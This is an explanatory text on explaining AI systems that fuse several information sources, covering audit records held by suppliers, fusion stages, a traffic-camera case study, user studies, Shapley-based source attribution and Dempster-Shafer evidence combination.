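All of this assumes that someone has the records an auditor asks for. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), no single party sees all the behaviour and risks of a complex AI system. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, applies this point to legal responsibility. A decision often comes from a chain of models, databases, software services, business rules and people that belong to different organisations, so the organisation that has to explain it often doesn't hold the evidence.

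A loan decision could involve a credit bureau that calculates a score, a software company whose product reads payslips, another company that runs the language model inside that product, and a bank that sets the threshold and has to answer the applicant. Jankov and Piernot report that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing. The bank might therefore know that the software read an income of £2,000 from a payslip that says £3,000, but not which version of the model made the mistake or whether its supplier has since corrected it.

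The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically once its postponed duties apply, which should improve the logs but won't necessarily give the bank access to everything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence most useful for finding a cause, such as weights and training data, usually stays with the provider, and that there is no standard procedure for obtaining it. Prompts and retrieved documents may disappear as soon as the system answers, unless someone has arranged to store them. If the bank waits for a complaint before asking its suppliers for records, they may no longer exist, so it needs to agree with each supplier in advance what to keep, for how long, and who may see it.

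## How can a system that combines several sources explain its conclusion?

Suppose a bank has kept the credit bureau's score, the income its software read from a payslip, and the applicant's account history. It still has to explain how these *sources*, or separate origins of information, led to one recommendation. Combining sources into one conclusion is called *fusion*, and how much the bank can explain depends a good deal on the stage at which it does this.

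In *early fusion*, a single model processes the combined raw data from all sources. In *late fusion*, a separate model draws a conclusion from each source, and a further step combines the conclusions. For example, software might use photographs and a list of specifications to check whether a used car is overpriced. Heavily worn seats and low mileage are each unremarkable, but together they suggest that someone has tampered with the odometer. An early-fusion model can learn this connection. A late-fusion system misses it if each model passes on only "price reasonable".

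Late fusion is easier to explain, though. Each component reaches its own conclusion, which can be explained separately, so a buyer can see that the photographs supported the price and the specifications didn't. The system only has to explain how it combined the conclusions, which may be as simple as a majority vote. With early fusion, LIME or a counterfactual still works on the model as a whole, but the model reaches no separate conclusion about the photographs. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, point out that jointly trained models often rely on whichever source is easier to learn from. Some models that answer questions about pictures largely ignore the picture, and their accuracy doesn't reveal this. A developer can ask a jointly trained model to judge the photographs alone, but the answer is a new output, not a step in the original decision.

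### Two ways to judge London traffic

The traffic system that Harborne and colleagues built in 2018 is an example of late fusion. It uses London's public traffic cameras, and two components separately judge whether a road is congested. In the table, precision is the share of "congested" outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of congested cases that the component finds.

| | Image classifier | Speed-based reasoner |
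|---|---|---|
| Input | A still image | A few seconds of video and the road's speed limit |
| Method | A neural network trained on labelled images | A hand-written rule about how fast the cars are moving |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Explanations | A saliency map, a list of cars in the highlighted regions, and training images with similar ratings | The speed limit, the measured traffic flow, and the rule |

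The classifier is more accurate than the reasoner, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Its training and test images came from the same five locations on the same day, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar road could be lower. The labels for the videos also came from people who saw only still images. They might have labelled a road congested when it was full of cars that were moving well, and the reasoner's correct answer would then have counted as an error. However, the published counts for the reasoner give a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, slightly below the reported figures.

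The reasoner first finds moving shapes in the video. A car detector checks every thirtieth frame to establish which of the shapes are cars, and the system averages their speeds in pixels. It then computes a flow score from this average $\bar v$ and the speed limit $s$:

$$f = \tanh\bigl(\bar v \times \tanh(0.08\,s)\bigr)$$

The function $\tanh$ maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1. If $f$ is 0.4 or less, the output is "congested". The reasoner can display these numbers and the rule as its explanation, much as MYCIN displayed its rules.

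Harborne and colleagues describe $f$ as a ratio between the cars' speed and the speed limit, which would fall as the limit rises, but the formula gives slightly higher scores on roads with higher limits. With an average speed of 0.45, for example, the score is 0.39 where the limit is 20 and 0.42 where it is 30, so the same movement counts as congestion on the first road and as flowing traffic on the second. This may be a misprint, but if the system uses the formula, "traffic is slow for this road" would be a misleading summary of its reasoning. Anyone who sees the formula can catch this problem, which would be much harder with the neural network.

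### From a picture to a list of cars

The classifier's saliency map consists of highlighted regions of the camera image, so sharing the map means sharing much of the image. To avoid this, the system hides everything outside the regions that contributed most to the classification "congested", runs the car detector on what is left, and sends the user only the classification and a list of the cars detected.

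The system looks for objects that a short database relates to congestion, which in this study were cars. A list of the objects it finds takes far less bandwidth than an image, and a computer can check it automatically. If the classifier's output is "congested" but the list is empty, the system can refer the case to a person.

To test whether the lists were useful, Harborne and colleagues compared the classifier's congestion rating, the number of cars on the list, and the reasoner's congestion rating across 733 videos and matching images. The classifier's rating had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the number of cars and 0.41 with the reasoner's rating. The correlation between the number of cars and the reasoner's rating was only 0.20, which suggests that counting cars and measuring their speed provide fairly different evidence, a good reason to have both.

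Harborne and colleagues take the 0.61 correlation as a sign that the list explains the classifier's output, but it doesn't show that the list is faithful. Congested roads have more cars on them, so any accurate classifier's ratings would tend to rise with the number of cars in almost any large part of the image. A network that relied on brake lights or rush-hour lighting could produce the same correlation. A better test would be to erase the cars from some images and see whether the rating falls. The researchers also didn't test the explanations on users, so we don't know whether a traffic controller would make better decisions with the list.

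Mistakes in the map also carry over to the list. *Provisioning Robust and Interpretable AI/ML-based Service Bundles*, a follow-up by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, shows a clear road that the classifier wrongly rated as congested, with highlighted regions that contain no real evidence of congestion. The automatic check would catch a case like this only if those regions contained no car. The reasoner and the list also depend on the same car detector, so if it misses cars at night, the second opinion and the explanation of the first may both fail.

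### What to report when the components disagree

The system treats the classifier's output as the main conclusion and adds the reasoner's output as a second clause. When they agree, the user reads that the location "appears congested and there appears to be a low level of traffic flow". When they disagree, the second clause becomes "but there appears to be a high level of traffic flow".

The disagreement is useful to know about, but the sentence doesn't tell the user how much it matters. We can estimate this from the published counts if we assume that the two components make their mistakes independently. About 43% of the labelled images show congestion. The classifier outputs "congested" for 96.1% of congested cases and 1.52% of clear ones. The reasoner outputs "flowing" for 15.3% of congested cases and 77.2% of clear ones. When the classifier's output is "congested" and the reasoner's is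 "flowing", the odds that the road is congested are

$$\frac{0.43}{0.57} \times \frac{0.961}{0.0152} \times \frac{0.153}{0.772} \approx 9.4$$

or about 90%. With the classifier alone the figure would be 98%, and with both components in agreement it would be over 99%. The sentence with "but" sounds like an even contest, yet the road is probably congested. Adding "about 90% likely" would make the explanation much more useful, although the true figure could differ if fog or darkness misleads both components at once.

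Other systems need different rules for settling a disagreement between components. Harborne, Raghavendra and colleagues list several in *Reasoning and Learning Services for Coalition Situational Understanding*: a system can favour the component with the better record or the more confident output, apply a fixed preference, or show both outputs to a person and ask for a judgement. The explanation should include the rule the system applied, because in a close case that rule determines the conclusion.

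The same paper suggests using a readable model to explain an opaque one. In its example, a readable regression tree and a neural network both predict traffic speeds from the weather forecast and current speeds on the road and its neighbours. The tree is 89% accurate, and the network is slightly more accurate. When their predictions agree, the tree's reasoning serves as an explanation for the network's prediction. This is risky because, as Rudin pointed out, two models can agree on an output for different reasons. The tree might predict slow traffic because of snow while the network responds to a queue on the next road. Presenting the tree's reasoning as independent support for the prediction would be more accurate. The approach also provides no explanation when the models disagree, which is when the user most needs one.

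Preece and colleagues go further and let the user request a type of explanation, which the software uses to choose the components. It selects the image classifier if the user asks for a saliency map, and the reasoner if the user asks for a transparent explanation. The user may not realise that asking for a different explanation also changes which model judges the road, and that the transparent explanation comes with the less accurate judgement. Preece and colleagues also allow a minimum accuracy to be set for a task, which would at least rule out components that are too inaccurate.

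### Agreement persuades people more than conflict warns them

Showing each source's verdict ought to help people spot bad advice, since they could accept a conclusion when the sources agree and look more closely when they don't. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the overall verdict, and half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations.

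The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether the two separate verdicts agreed or conflicted. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the advice, but people took it as one:

| Separate verdicts | Followed the advice when it was right | Rejected the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
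| Conflicted, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflicted and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants followed the AI's advice more often when they could see that the separate verdicts agreed, whether the advice was good or bad. Seeing the verdicts conflict had almost no effect. Participants made the right decision 61.8% of the time with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the separate verdicts and explanations, which was still less often than if they had copied the AI every time.

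The experiment may underestimate what a good explanation of conflict could do. Mishra and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1 separately for each of the three verdicts, so the overall verdict wasn't based on the other two. They also did not let the explanation of the overall verdict mention any conflict. Participants could see that the photographs and specifications led to different verdicts, but not why the overall verdict matched one of them.

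In other settings, agreement is evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five decision trees, each 70% accurate and each with a written explanation. Participants predicted incomes, reoffending, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. People with three advisers predicted incomes correctly about 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Three advisers also helped on the dating task, but not significantly on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

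Unanimous advice was more often correct here, but people also found it hard to resist when it was wrong. In the income task, people who began with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers gave the wrong one, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented. A dissenting adviser also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer when it was right, from 90% to 46%. When five advisers split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

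Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they don't share the same mistakes. Two sources that are each right 80% of the time and err independently are right 94% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. If one copies the other, the figure stays at 80%. Two credit bureaus that both report a debt may have taken it from the same mistaken court record. An explanation that mentions both bureaus should therefore also mention the shared record, or the applicant and the loan officer will think there is twice as much evidence as there is.

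Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, stating what a conflict implies about the reliability of the advice, and explaining the conflict. They haven't tested these ideas. The first would probably work for a while, but regular users would soon learn that the sources agree whenever no separate verdicts appear. The second seems more promising, as with the 90% in the traffic example, but the designer needs data on how often the advice is wrong when the sources conflict. Another option is to show users an argument against the recommendation. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people judging whether reviews were deceptive followed bad advice less often when they saw an explanation for the opposite answer. That result comes from a single task, and Bansal and colleagues had found no clear benefit from a similar design.

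### A model that reads the other models' reasons

A language model can do the combining by reading the other components' explanations. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with four models that process both images and text. For each of 200,000 pairs of photographs, every model estimated how similar the faces were, from 0 to 1, and wrote a justification. A third model then combined the outputs of two others. The researchers varied what this model received and measured the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

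| What the combining model received | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|
| None (best single model) | 1.30% |
| Two scores | 1.17% |
| Two scores and their justifications | 1.22% |
| Two scores and the photographs | 1.08% |
| Two scores, their justifications and the photographs | 1.06% |

Combining models reduced errors, but the written justifications contributed almost nothing to the improvement. Whether combining helps also depends on the threshold. At a threshold that wrongly matches only one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the combination with the lowest equal error rate misses 30.5% of true matches, while the best single model misses 21.4% and dedicated face-recognition software about 6%. The combination would therefore be a worse choice than either for a police force worried about arresting the wrong person.

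The justifications sometimes revealed why a score was wrong. For one group photograph, the combining model detected that the other two had compared the wrong people, but it still lowered its own correct, high score "to reflect the conflict". When two scores were far apart, such as 0.95 and 0.00, a combining model that had the justifications but no photographs usually gave a score near the lower one. That score could look like a careful weighing of the reasons even if it mostly reflected a tendency to choose the lower number. Always choosing the lower number is cautious if a false match is the main danger, but it isn't more accurate if the lower score is wrong.

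Other justifications were specific and plausible but supported wrong answers. One model gave photographs of two different people a score of 0.92, and its justification referred to their eyes, noses and jawlines. Those features may well have been similar, but that wasn't enough to show that the photographs were of the same person. Estrada-Real and colleagues conclude that combining models enriches explanations, but they base this on their own reading of selected difficult cases and didn't test whether the text helps anyone catch a false match.

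A combining model can also pick up mistakes from its sources. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that make decisions from images and text. When given an incorrect judgement from elsewhere, the models changed an average of 20.14% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Text that conflicted with an image could change a decision even if the model rejected the same text when it assessed it separately. It is therefore important for the bank to store each component's original output, because nobody can tell from the final explanation alone whether a component was wrong from the start or the combining model overruled one that was right.

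### Text and pictures together

A system can use several media as input, as the traffic system does, or explain its output in several media. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) includes both under the same heading, but the two uses raise different problems. A model that uses only X-rays can produce a written explanation and a saliency map that may not match.

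In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested both forms on 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant assessed 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. When the AI was wrong, participants were right about 7 percentage points less often with only the text than with both, and 6 points less often than with only the map. They still ranked the text-only version highest on average. They also thought the AI was less accurate with only a map than with only text, although the same classifier produced all the advice.

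Three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. When good explanations came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with both text and a map than with no explanation. An accurate description of the image could do harm if it came with a wrong diagnosis, because it made the diagnosis more believable. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions, so a hospital can't expect better diagnoses just from adding a second form of explanation.

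Kayser and colleagues rated each combined explanation as a whole, so the results don't show what people do when the text and the map contradict each other. Suppose the text describes fluid in the left lung while the map highlights the right. The map came from the classifier, but a separate part of the model, trained on sentences from radiologists' reports, wrote the text. The map may fairly reflect what influenced the classifier, and the text may be what a radiologist would typically write about that diagnosis. The contradiction gives the doctor a good reason to examine the X-ray again before accepting the advice, although it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The system should therefore point out the contradiction rather than hide it in a summary.

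The traffic system's list can't contradict its map in this way, because the software makes the list from the map. That keeps the explanation consistent, but the list therefore provides no independent check.

### Layers, and sources that must stay secret

Few people want to see a map, a rule, a list and two verdicts all at once. *Supporting User Fusion of AI Services through Conversational Explanations* (Braines, Tomsett and Preece, 2019) proposes letting people ask for what they need in a conversation. The proposal is for systems that software assembles automatically for a single request, so even the operator may not know which components were used. A user could ask about the result, the components or the data behind them. In the traffic system, the first answer might be the sentence about congestion, and further questions could bring the list of cars, then the reasoner's rule, and finally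 the accuracy of each component.

Braines and colleagues also expect that some users may not know everything about the system or its data. For example, one organisation may let another use its conclusions but not its images. In their coalition paper, Harborne and colleagues warn that if the system just deletes the sensitive part of an explanation, users may have no reason to trust the result. Listing the objects in an image is a good compromise when the image is sensitive but the objects are not. The list wouldn't protect anyone if it included something private, such as a wheelchair outside a particular house. The recipient also can't check the list against the image, so someone with access to both should test a sample.

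Late fusion would also let a bank that uses a confidential fraud database rerun the combining step without it and tell the applicant whether the result would have been the same. If so, the applicant can concentrate on the sources they are allowed to see. If not, they know that the database changed the result and can ask an authority or a court to examine the database, as the CJEU requires for disputed trade secrets.

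Explaining everything except one source can also reveal that source's result. Suppose the bank approves a loan if at least two of three checks are favourable, and shows a refused applicant that the income check was favourable. The applicant can work out that the credit and fraud checks were both unfavourable. To keep the fraud result secret, the bank would also have to withhold the income result or the voting rule, which would leave the applicant less to contest. This is harder to control in a conversational system, because a user may be able to infer a withheld result by combining several answers that are harmless on their own.

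## How much did each source contribute?

A bank that combines a credit bureau's report with an applicant's bank statements may want to state how much each source counted. It can do this by treating each source as a single player in the Shapley calculation. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, did this for a model that predicts car insurance claims from 23 inputs, which they grouped into personal information, track record and details of the car. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted chance of a claim, while the track record and to some extent the car raised it. Three numbers are easier to read than 23 and much quicker to compute. Sorting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than ten trillion.

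The bank could also remove one source, run the model again and see how far the score drops. To compare the two methods, suppose an applicant scores 0.2 with neither source and 0.7 with both, and the bank approves scores of 0.6 or higher.

| | Redundant sources | Sources that matter only jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score with the bureau's report only | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score with the bank statements only | 0.7 | 0.2 |
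| Score with both | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gain from one source alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss from removing one source | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each source | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With two sources, the Shapley value is the average of the gain and the loss. This average is the same in both cases, but the right decision may differ. A loan officer who doubts the bureau's report can still approve the applicant whose sources are redundant, because the bank statements alone give 0.7. In the other case, the approval depends on the report. An auditor who asks what happens when the bureau's service fails would also get opposite answers in the two cases. Neither the officer nor the auditor can tell from a single share per source whether the approval would stand without the report, which is what they most need to know.

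Removal can also mislead. When the two sources are redundant, it gives each a contribution of zero, although removing both lowers the score by 0.5. With only two sources, the bank could report the score for all four combinations, but five sources have 32 combinations, so a summary becomes more useful.

### Interaction terms

The obvious repair is to report what the sources do together as a separate number. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, do this for models that classify an image and a text. If $v$ is the score with the sources in brackets, source $A$ gets its gain alone, $v(A) - v(\varnothing)$, and the *interaction* is whatever remains:

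$$\Phi_{AB} = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The redundant sources have gains of 0.5 each and an interaction of −0.5, while the joint sources have gains of 0 each and an interaction of +0.5. Ordinary Shapley values add half of the interaction to each source's gain, so each source gets 0.25 in both cases.

*MultiSHAP* (2025) interprets a negative interaction between two sources as either redundancy or conflict. Suppose the score is 0.2 with neither source, 0.7 with the bureau's report alone, 0.1 with the statements alone, and 0.2 with both. The interaction is −0.4, and it reflects conflict, because the report alone raises the score by 0.5 while the statements alone lower it by 0.1.

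The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence would each raise the probability of repayment from 0.2 to 0.7. Together they raise it only to about 0.96, because a probability can't exceed 1. The interaction is −0.24 on the probability scale, which looks like partial redundancy, but zero in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of repayment to the probability of default). Hasić and colleagues use log-odds, which seems the better choice for a model that outputs probabilities.

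They also drop the minus signs when they convert the three numbers into percentages for display. The redundant sources would then get one third each, and their interaction the remaining third. Two sources that reinforce each other, scoring 0.4 each alone and 0.8 together from a baseline of 0.2, would get the same percentages. Published percentages should keep the signs to distinguish the two cases.

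A source's share can still expose a fault. Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays and reports, after adding a hospital's marker to 6% of the images as a false cue for "abnormal". The image accounted for 18.8% of the attribution on average in ordinary cases, and 77.7% when the classifier followed the marker. By flagging the 10% most unusual attribution profiles, the method caught every marked case it was tested on and raised no false alarms, though there were at most ten cases of each type. It also searches for counterfactuals, and in one example erasing the marker changed "abnormal" to "normal". An auditor would need that second step because an unusual share may be legitimate. The method would also miss a false cue that appears in most of the images, because the resulting profile would look normal.

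### How large are interactions in practice?

In several recent measurements, interactions account for only a few per cent of a model's behaviour. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a training method designed to strengthen interactions raised their share from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital records and from 5.78% to 7.32% on a dataset about humour. *InfMasking* (2026) reports an increase from 0.25% to 8.91% on another dataset, but still describes the levels on real data as modest.

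*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) works through an example with tissue images and gene data from people with brain tumours. The images alone give a risk score of 0.4, the gene data alone give 0.6, and the two together give 1.05, which is 0.05 more than their sum. The paper puts the interaction at 2.4% of the total because it counts half of that 0.05 as part of the images' own contribution. The full 0.05 would be 4.8%. With either figure, the model does little more than add the two sources together, so giving each source a separate share would describe it quite well.

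Hasić and colleagues found much more interaction when they tested a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 published dermatology cases. Interaction made up 28% to 38% of the attribution, depending on the length of the written description. The studies used different baselines and formulas, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a bank can't assume that its own model is additive.

Small test sets can also make the estimates unreliable. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck* also tried datasets with 686 and 138 test cases, where the estimates varied too much to compare training methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) therefore gives a range for each source's contribution, which would keep readers from making too much of a difference between 31% and 34%.

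Removing a source can also misstate how much it contributed. *Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined separately trained models for text, sound and images, then removed sources. The benefit of combining shrank and sometimes became negative, so a model that used one remaining source, and whose input hadn't changed, could be more accurate than the combination. A drop in performance after removal may therefore partly reflect the system's difficulty handling missing sources. To find out how much information the missing source added, the bank should compare the full system with one trained without that source.

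### Why the parts may not add up to the source

Banks often already have Shapley values for single inputs, but adding these up by source can give a different total from the value of the source as a whole.

Suppose a lender adds 0.3 to the score only if the bureau reports a clean payment history and low debts, and the payslip shows enough income. The baseline applicant meets none of these conditions, and the actual applicant meets all three. Each input then has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the bureau's two inputs total 0.2 and the payslip's one input gets 0.1. If the players are the two sources instead of the three inputs, each source gets 0.15 because both are equally necessary. The bureau's share is larger in the first calculation only because it delivered its information in two fields.

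The two totals differ because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, and two of this interaction's members come from the bureau. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests using the difference to measure such interactions between groups. Jullum and colleagues prove that the totals agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each source, and the sources are statistically independent. They add that real data rarely meet these conditions. A bureau that has to explain how it weighed types of data, as SCHUFA may, should therefore say which of the two calculations it used.

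The discrepancy can be worse when analysts ignore the signs before adding. If 180 video frames have values of 0.01, half of them positive and half negative, they cancel out, but their absolute values add up to 1.8. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, compared totals with averages per input for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. For one older model on one dataset, the shares were as follows:

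| | Video | Question | Answer choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by total | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Share by average per input | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The answer choices rank first in one row and last in the other. Neither row is wrong, but totals overstate a source that has many inputs, and averages understate a source that spreads useful information over many of them. In models that take in more than 100 frames, each frame contributed very little, even where the video as a whole mattered. Treating each source as a single player avoids both distortions.

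### Information in the data

The numbers so far describe a model. A model may treat two sources as unrelated although the data contain something that only the pair reveals, such as the worn seats and low mileage of a used car. *Partial information decomposition* measures what the sources could tell anyone about the outcome. It divides this information into four parts: what both sources provide (redundant, $R$), what only one of them provides (unique, $U_1$ and $U_2$), and what emerges only from the two together (joint or synergistic, $S$). If $I$ is the amount of information about the outcome $Y$, in bits, then

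$$I(X_1; Y) = R + U_1 \qquad I(X_2; Y) = R + U_2 \qquad I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Two bureaus that copy the same court record provide only redundant information. A payslip and a bank statement provide joint information if an application is genuine exactly when the employer named on the payslip is the one paying into the account. Neither document alone shows whether the application is genuine, but the two together do.

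The three equations have four unknowns, so researchers must also define redundancy before they can solve them, and they have proposed several definitions. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) calls it an open challenge to measure the information shared by three variables, which here are two sources and an outcome. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) tried other definitions and found that they could overestimate or underestimate the parts, or even make them negative. It also found that existing models capture redundant information relatively easily and joint information least well.

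That finding makes the comparison between data and model useful to an auditor. If the data contain joint information about fraud but the model's interaction term is close to zero, the model is probably missing that information, and the bank might do better to combine the raw documents in one model. If the data contain no joint information, an interaction term near zero is not a problem. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) applies the decomposition to a model's internal representations and criticizes shares based on absolute Shapley values for discarding both direction and interaction.

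### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

A large contribution doesn't mean that a source is right. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognition from sound and video, stresses that its Shapley values measure influence on the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. If the bureau has mixed up two people, its report may still contribute more than any other source.

Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, deals more directly with doubtful sources. Each source distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of possible answers. A doctor who is 70% sure of meningitis and otherwise has no idea can put 0.7 on meningitis and 0.3 on the set of all possible diseases. With ordinary probabilities, the doctor would have to divide that 0.3 among particular diseases.

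Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. The product goes to whatever the two sets have in common:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C) \qquad\quad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

$K$ is the *degree of conflict*, the mass on pairs of sets with no elements in common. The rule discards this mass and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1.

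The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected with a case that is still in dispute. One doctor puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour. Another puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The only answer they share is the tumour, which gets $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. Everything else is conflict, so $K = 0.9999$. After scaling, as *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates, the tumour's mass is

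$$\frac{0.0001}{1 - 0.9999} = 1$$

Both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely, yet the combined diagnosis is a tumour with complete certainty.

The result is less absurd than it looks. The first doctor assigned zero to concussion, and the second assigned zero to meningitis. If both were justified in ruling those diseases out completely, a tumour would be the only possibility left. But hardly any doctor could justify ruling out a disease completely. *DSmT* mentions Haenni's reply that the example is misleading, but objects that he solved a modified version of it.

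Other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several on a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1. Dempster's rule again gives certainty. One alternative puts 0.99 on "undecided", and another puts 0.81 on "one of the two diseases that the doctors favoured". Both seem more sensible for a hospital, though the first discards almost everything the doctors said. Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, add that Dempster's rule gives no result when $K = 1$, because it then divides zero by zero. They recommend their own theory.

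Whichever rule a system uses, it should report the conflict, $K$. Two doctors who were both certain of a tumour would also produce a final mass of 1 on it, with a conflict of zero. A doctor who sees only the conclusion can't tell this unanimous result from one that rests on a ten-thousandth of the original mass. $K$ is a crude warning, because two sources that both put 0.5 on each of two diseases have a conflict of 0.5 although they agree completely. It helps to show each source's own masses alongside $K$.

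### Discounting unreliable sources

*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that Dempster's rule assumes the sources are equally reliable and independent. *Discounting* relaxes the assumption of equal reliability by moving part of each source's mass to "undecided" before combining the sources.

Horizon, a 1990s prototype for submarine sonar teams, did this automatically. Its users had to identify vessels from sonar, radar, periscope sightings and intelligence reports. Each item of evidence was marked "certain", "probable" (the default) or "possible", and discounted by 0%, 20% or 40% respectively (Mansell, 2013, *A Target Classification Decision Aid*).

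Applying the default to Zadeh's doctors changes the outcome completely. Each doctor's 0.99 shrinks to 0.792 and each 0.01 to 0.008, and 0.2 becomes undecided. Dempster's rule then gives

| | No discount | 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0 | 0.44 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.44 |
| Brain tumour | 1 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.11 |
| Degree of conflict | 0.9999 | 0.64 |

A little doubt about each doctor removes the false certainty. The conflict is still high, so the hospital should order another test. Discounting may make close results inconclusive, and Mansell advises against it in such cases.

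Discounting doesn't correct for dependence between sources. If two bureaus each assign 0.6 to "will default" and leave 0.4 undecided, Dempster's rule raises the figure to 0.84, which is too high if both copied one court record. Horizon relied on its operators to notice when two intelligence reports quoted the same informant, and included a separate rule for evidence they suspected was dependent.

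It also offered Philippe Smets's version of the rule, which doesn't remove the conflict by rescaling. Horizon showed the conflicting mass as "unknown". Mansell suggests training users to read a high "unknown" value as a sign that the evidence conflicts, the vessel isn't in the database, or the vessel is disguising itself. The conflict can then inform a decision, and a bank might similarly treat a high value as a sign of mixed-up records or fraud.

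### The most influential evidence

Horizon explained a conclusion by naming the evidence that had most influenced it. It marked the link from that item in red and could list the most and least influential items in words. In Mansell's example, the item was an eyewitness report, which the user could then discount or remove before rerunning the calculation.

The ranking used a measure of information from work by Xu and Smets (2013), in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning*:

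$$I = -\sum_{a \subseteq \Theta} \log q(a) \qquad\quad q(a) = \sum_{B \supseteq a} m(B)$$

$\Theta$ is the set of all possible answers, and $q(a)$ is the total mass on sets that contain all of $a$. A source that leaves everything undecided has $q(a) = 1$ for every $a$, so it provides zero information. The more a source rules out, the smaller the values of $q$ and the larger $I$ becomes. For example, a bureau that puts 0.8 on "default" and leaves 0.2 undecided has an $I$ of 3.2, using natural logarithms. An employer's letter that puts 0.5 on "repay" and leaves the rest undecided has an $I$ of 1.4. Combining the two without scaling gives their sum, 4.6. The shares add up like this only when the sources give independent evidence about the same question.

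However, the measure doesn't show which conclusion a source supports. The bureau would get the same 3.2 if it had put its 0.8 on "repay". Suppose two other sources each put 0.7 on "repay", which gives them an $I$ of 2.4 each. Combined with the bureau's 0.8 on "default", the evidence favours repayment by 0.18 to 0.07 before scaling. The bureau would still rank as the most influential source, even though the conclusion contradicts its evidence. A loan officer who read "most influential: credit bureau" next to "likely to repay" would surely think the bureau's evidence supported repayment.

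Xu and Smets also describe removing one item of evidence at a time as an alternative, and their main example shows how much the two methods can differ. A captain wants to know how late a ship will arrive, given evidence about loading, the weather forecast and maintenance. The combined belief that the ship will be at most one day late is 0.266.

| Evidence | Information | Belief lost if removed |
|---|---|---|
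| Maintenance | 103.0 | 0.084 |
| Forecast | 67.6 | 0.266 |
| Loading | 60.5 | 0.181 |

Xu and Smets name maintenance as the most important evidence. That is defensible for the captain's overall picture, because the forecast also strengthened the case for a longer delay and maintenance did not. But the forecast better explains why the ship should be nearly on time, since almost none of that belief would remain without it. The losses add up to 0.531, twice the belief they are supposed to explain, because the three items matter largely in combination. Mansell tested Horizon only on synthetic data, so we don't know whether naming one item helped sonar teams make better decisions.

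### Reliability for a particular claim

Users could change Horizon's discount rates, and the theory doesn't determine which rates are right. A bank could base them on its own records, such as how often its software misreads a payslip. One rate per source may be too crude. If the software misreads 2% of digital payslips and 20% of photographed ones, an average rate would discount the digital ones too much and the photographed ones too little.

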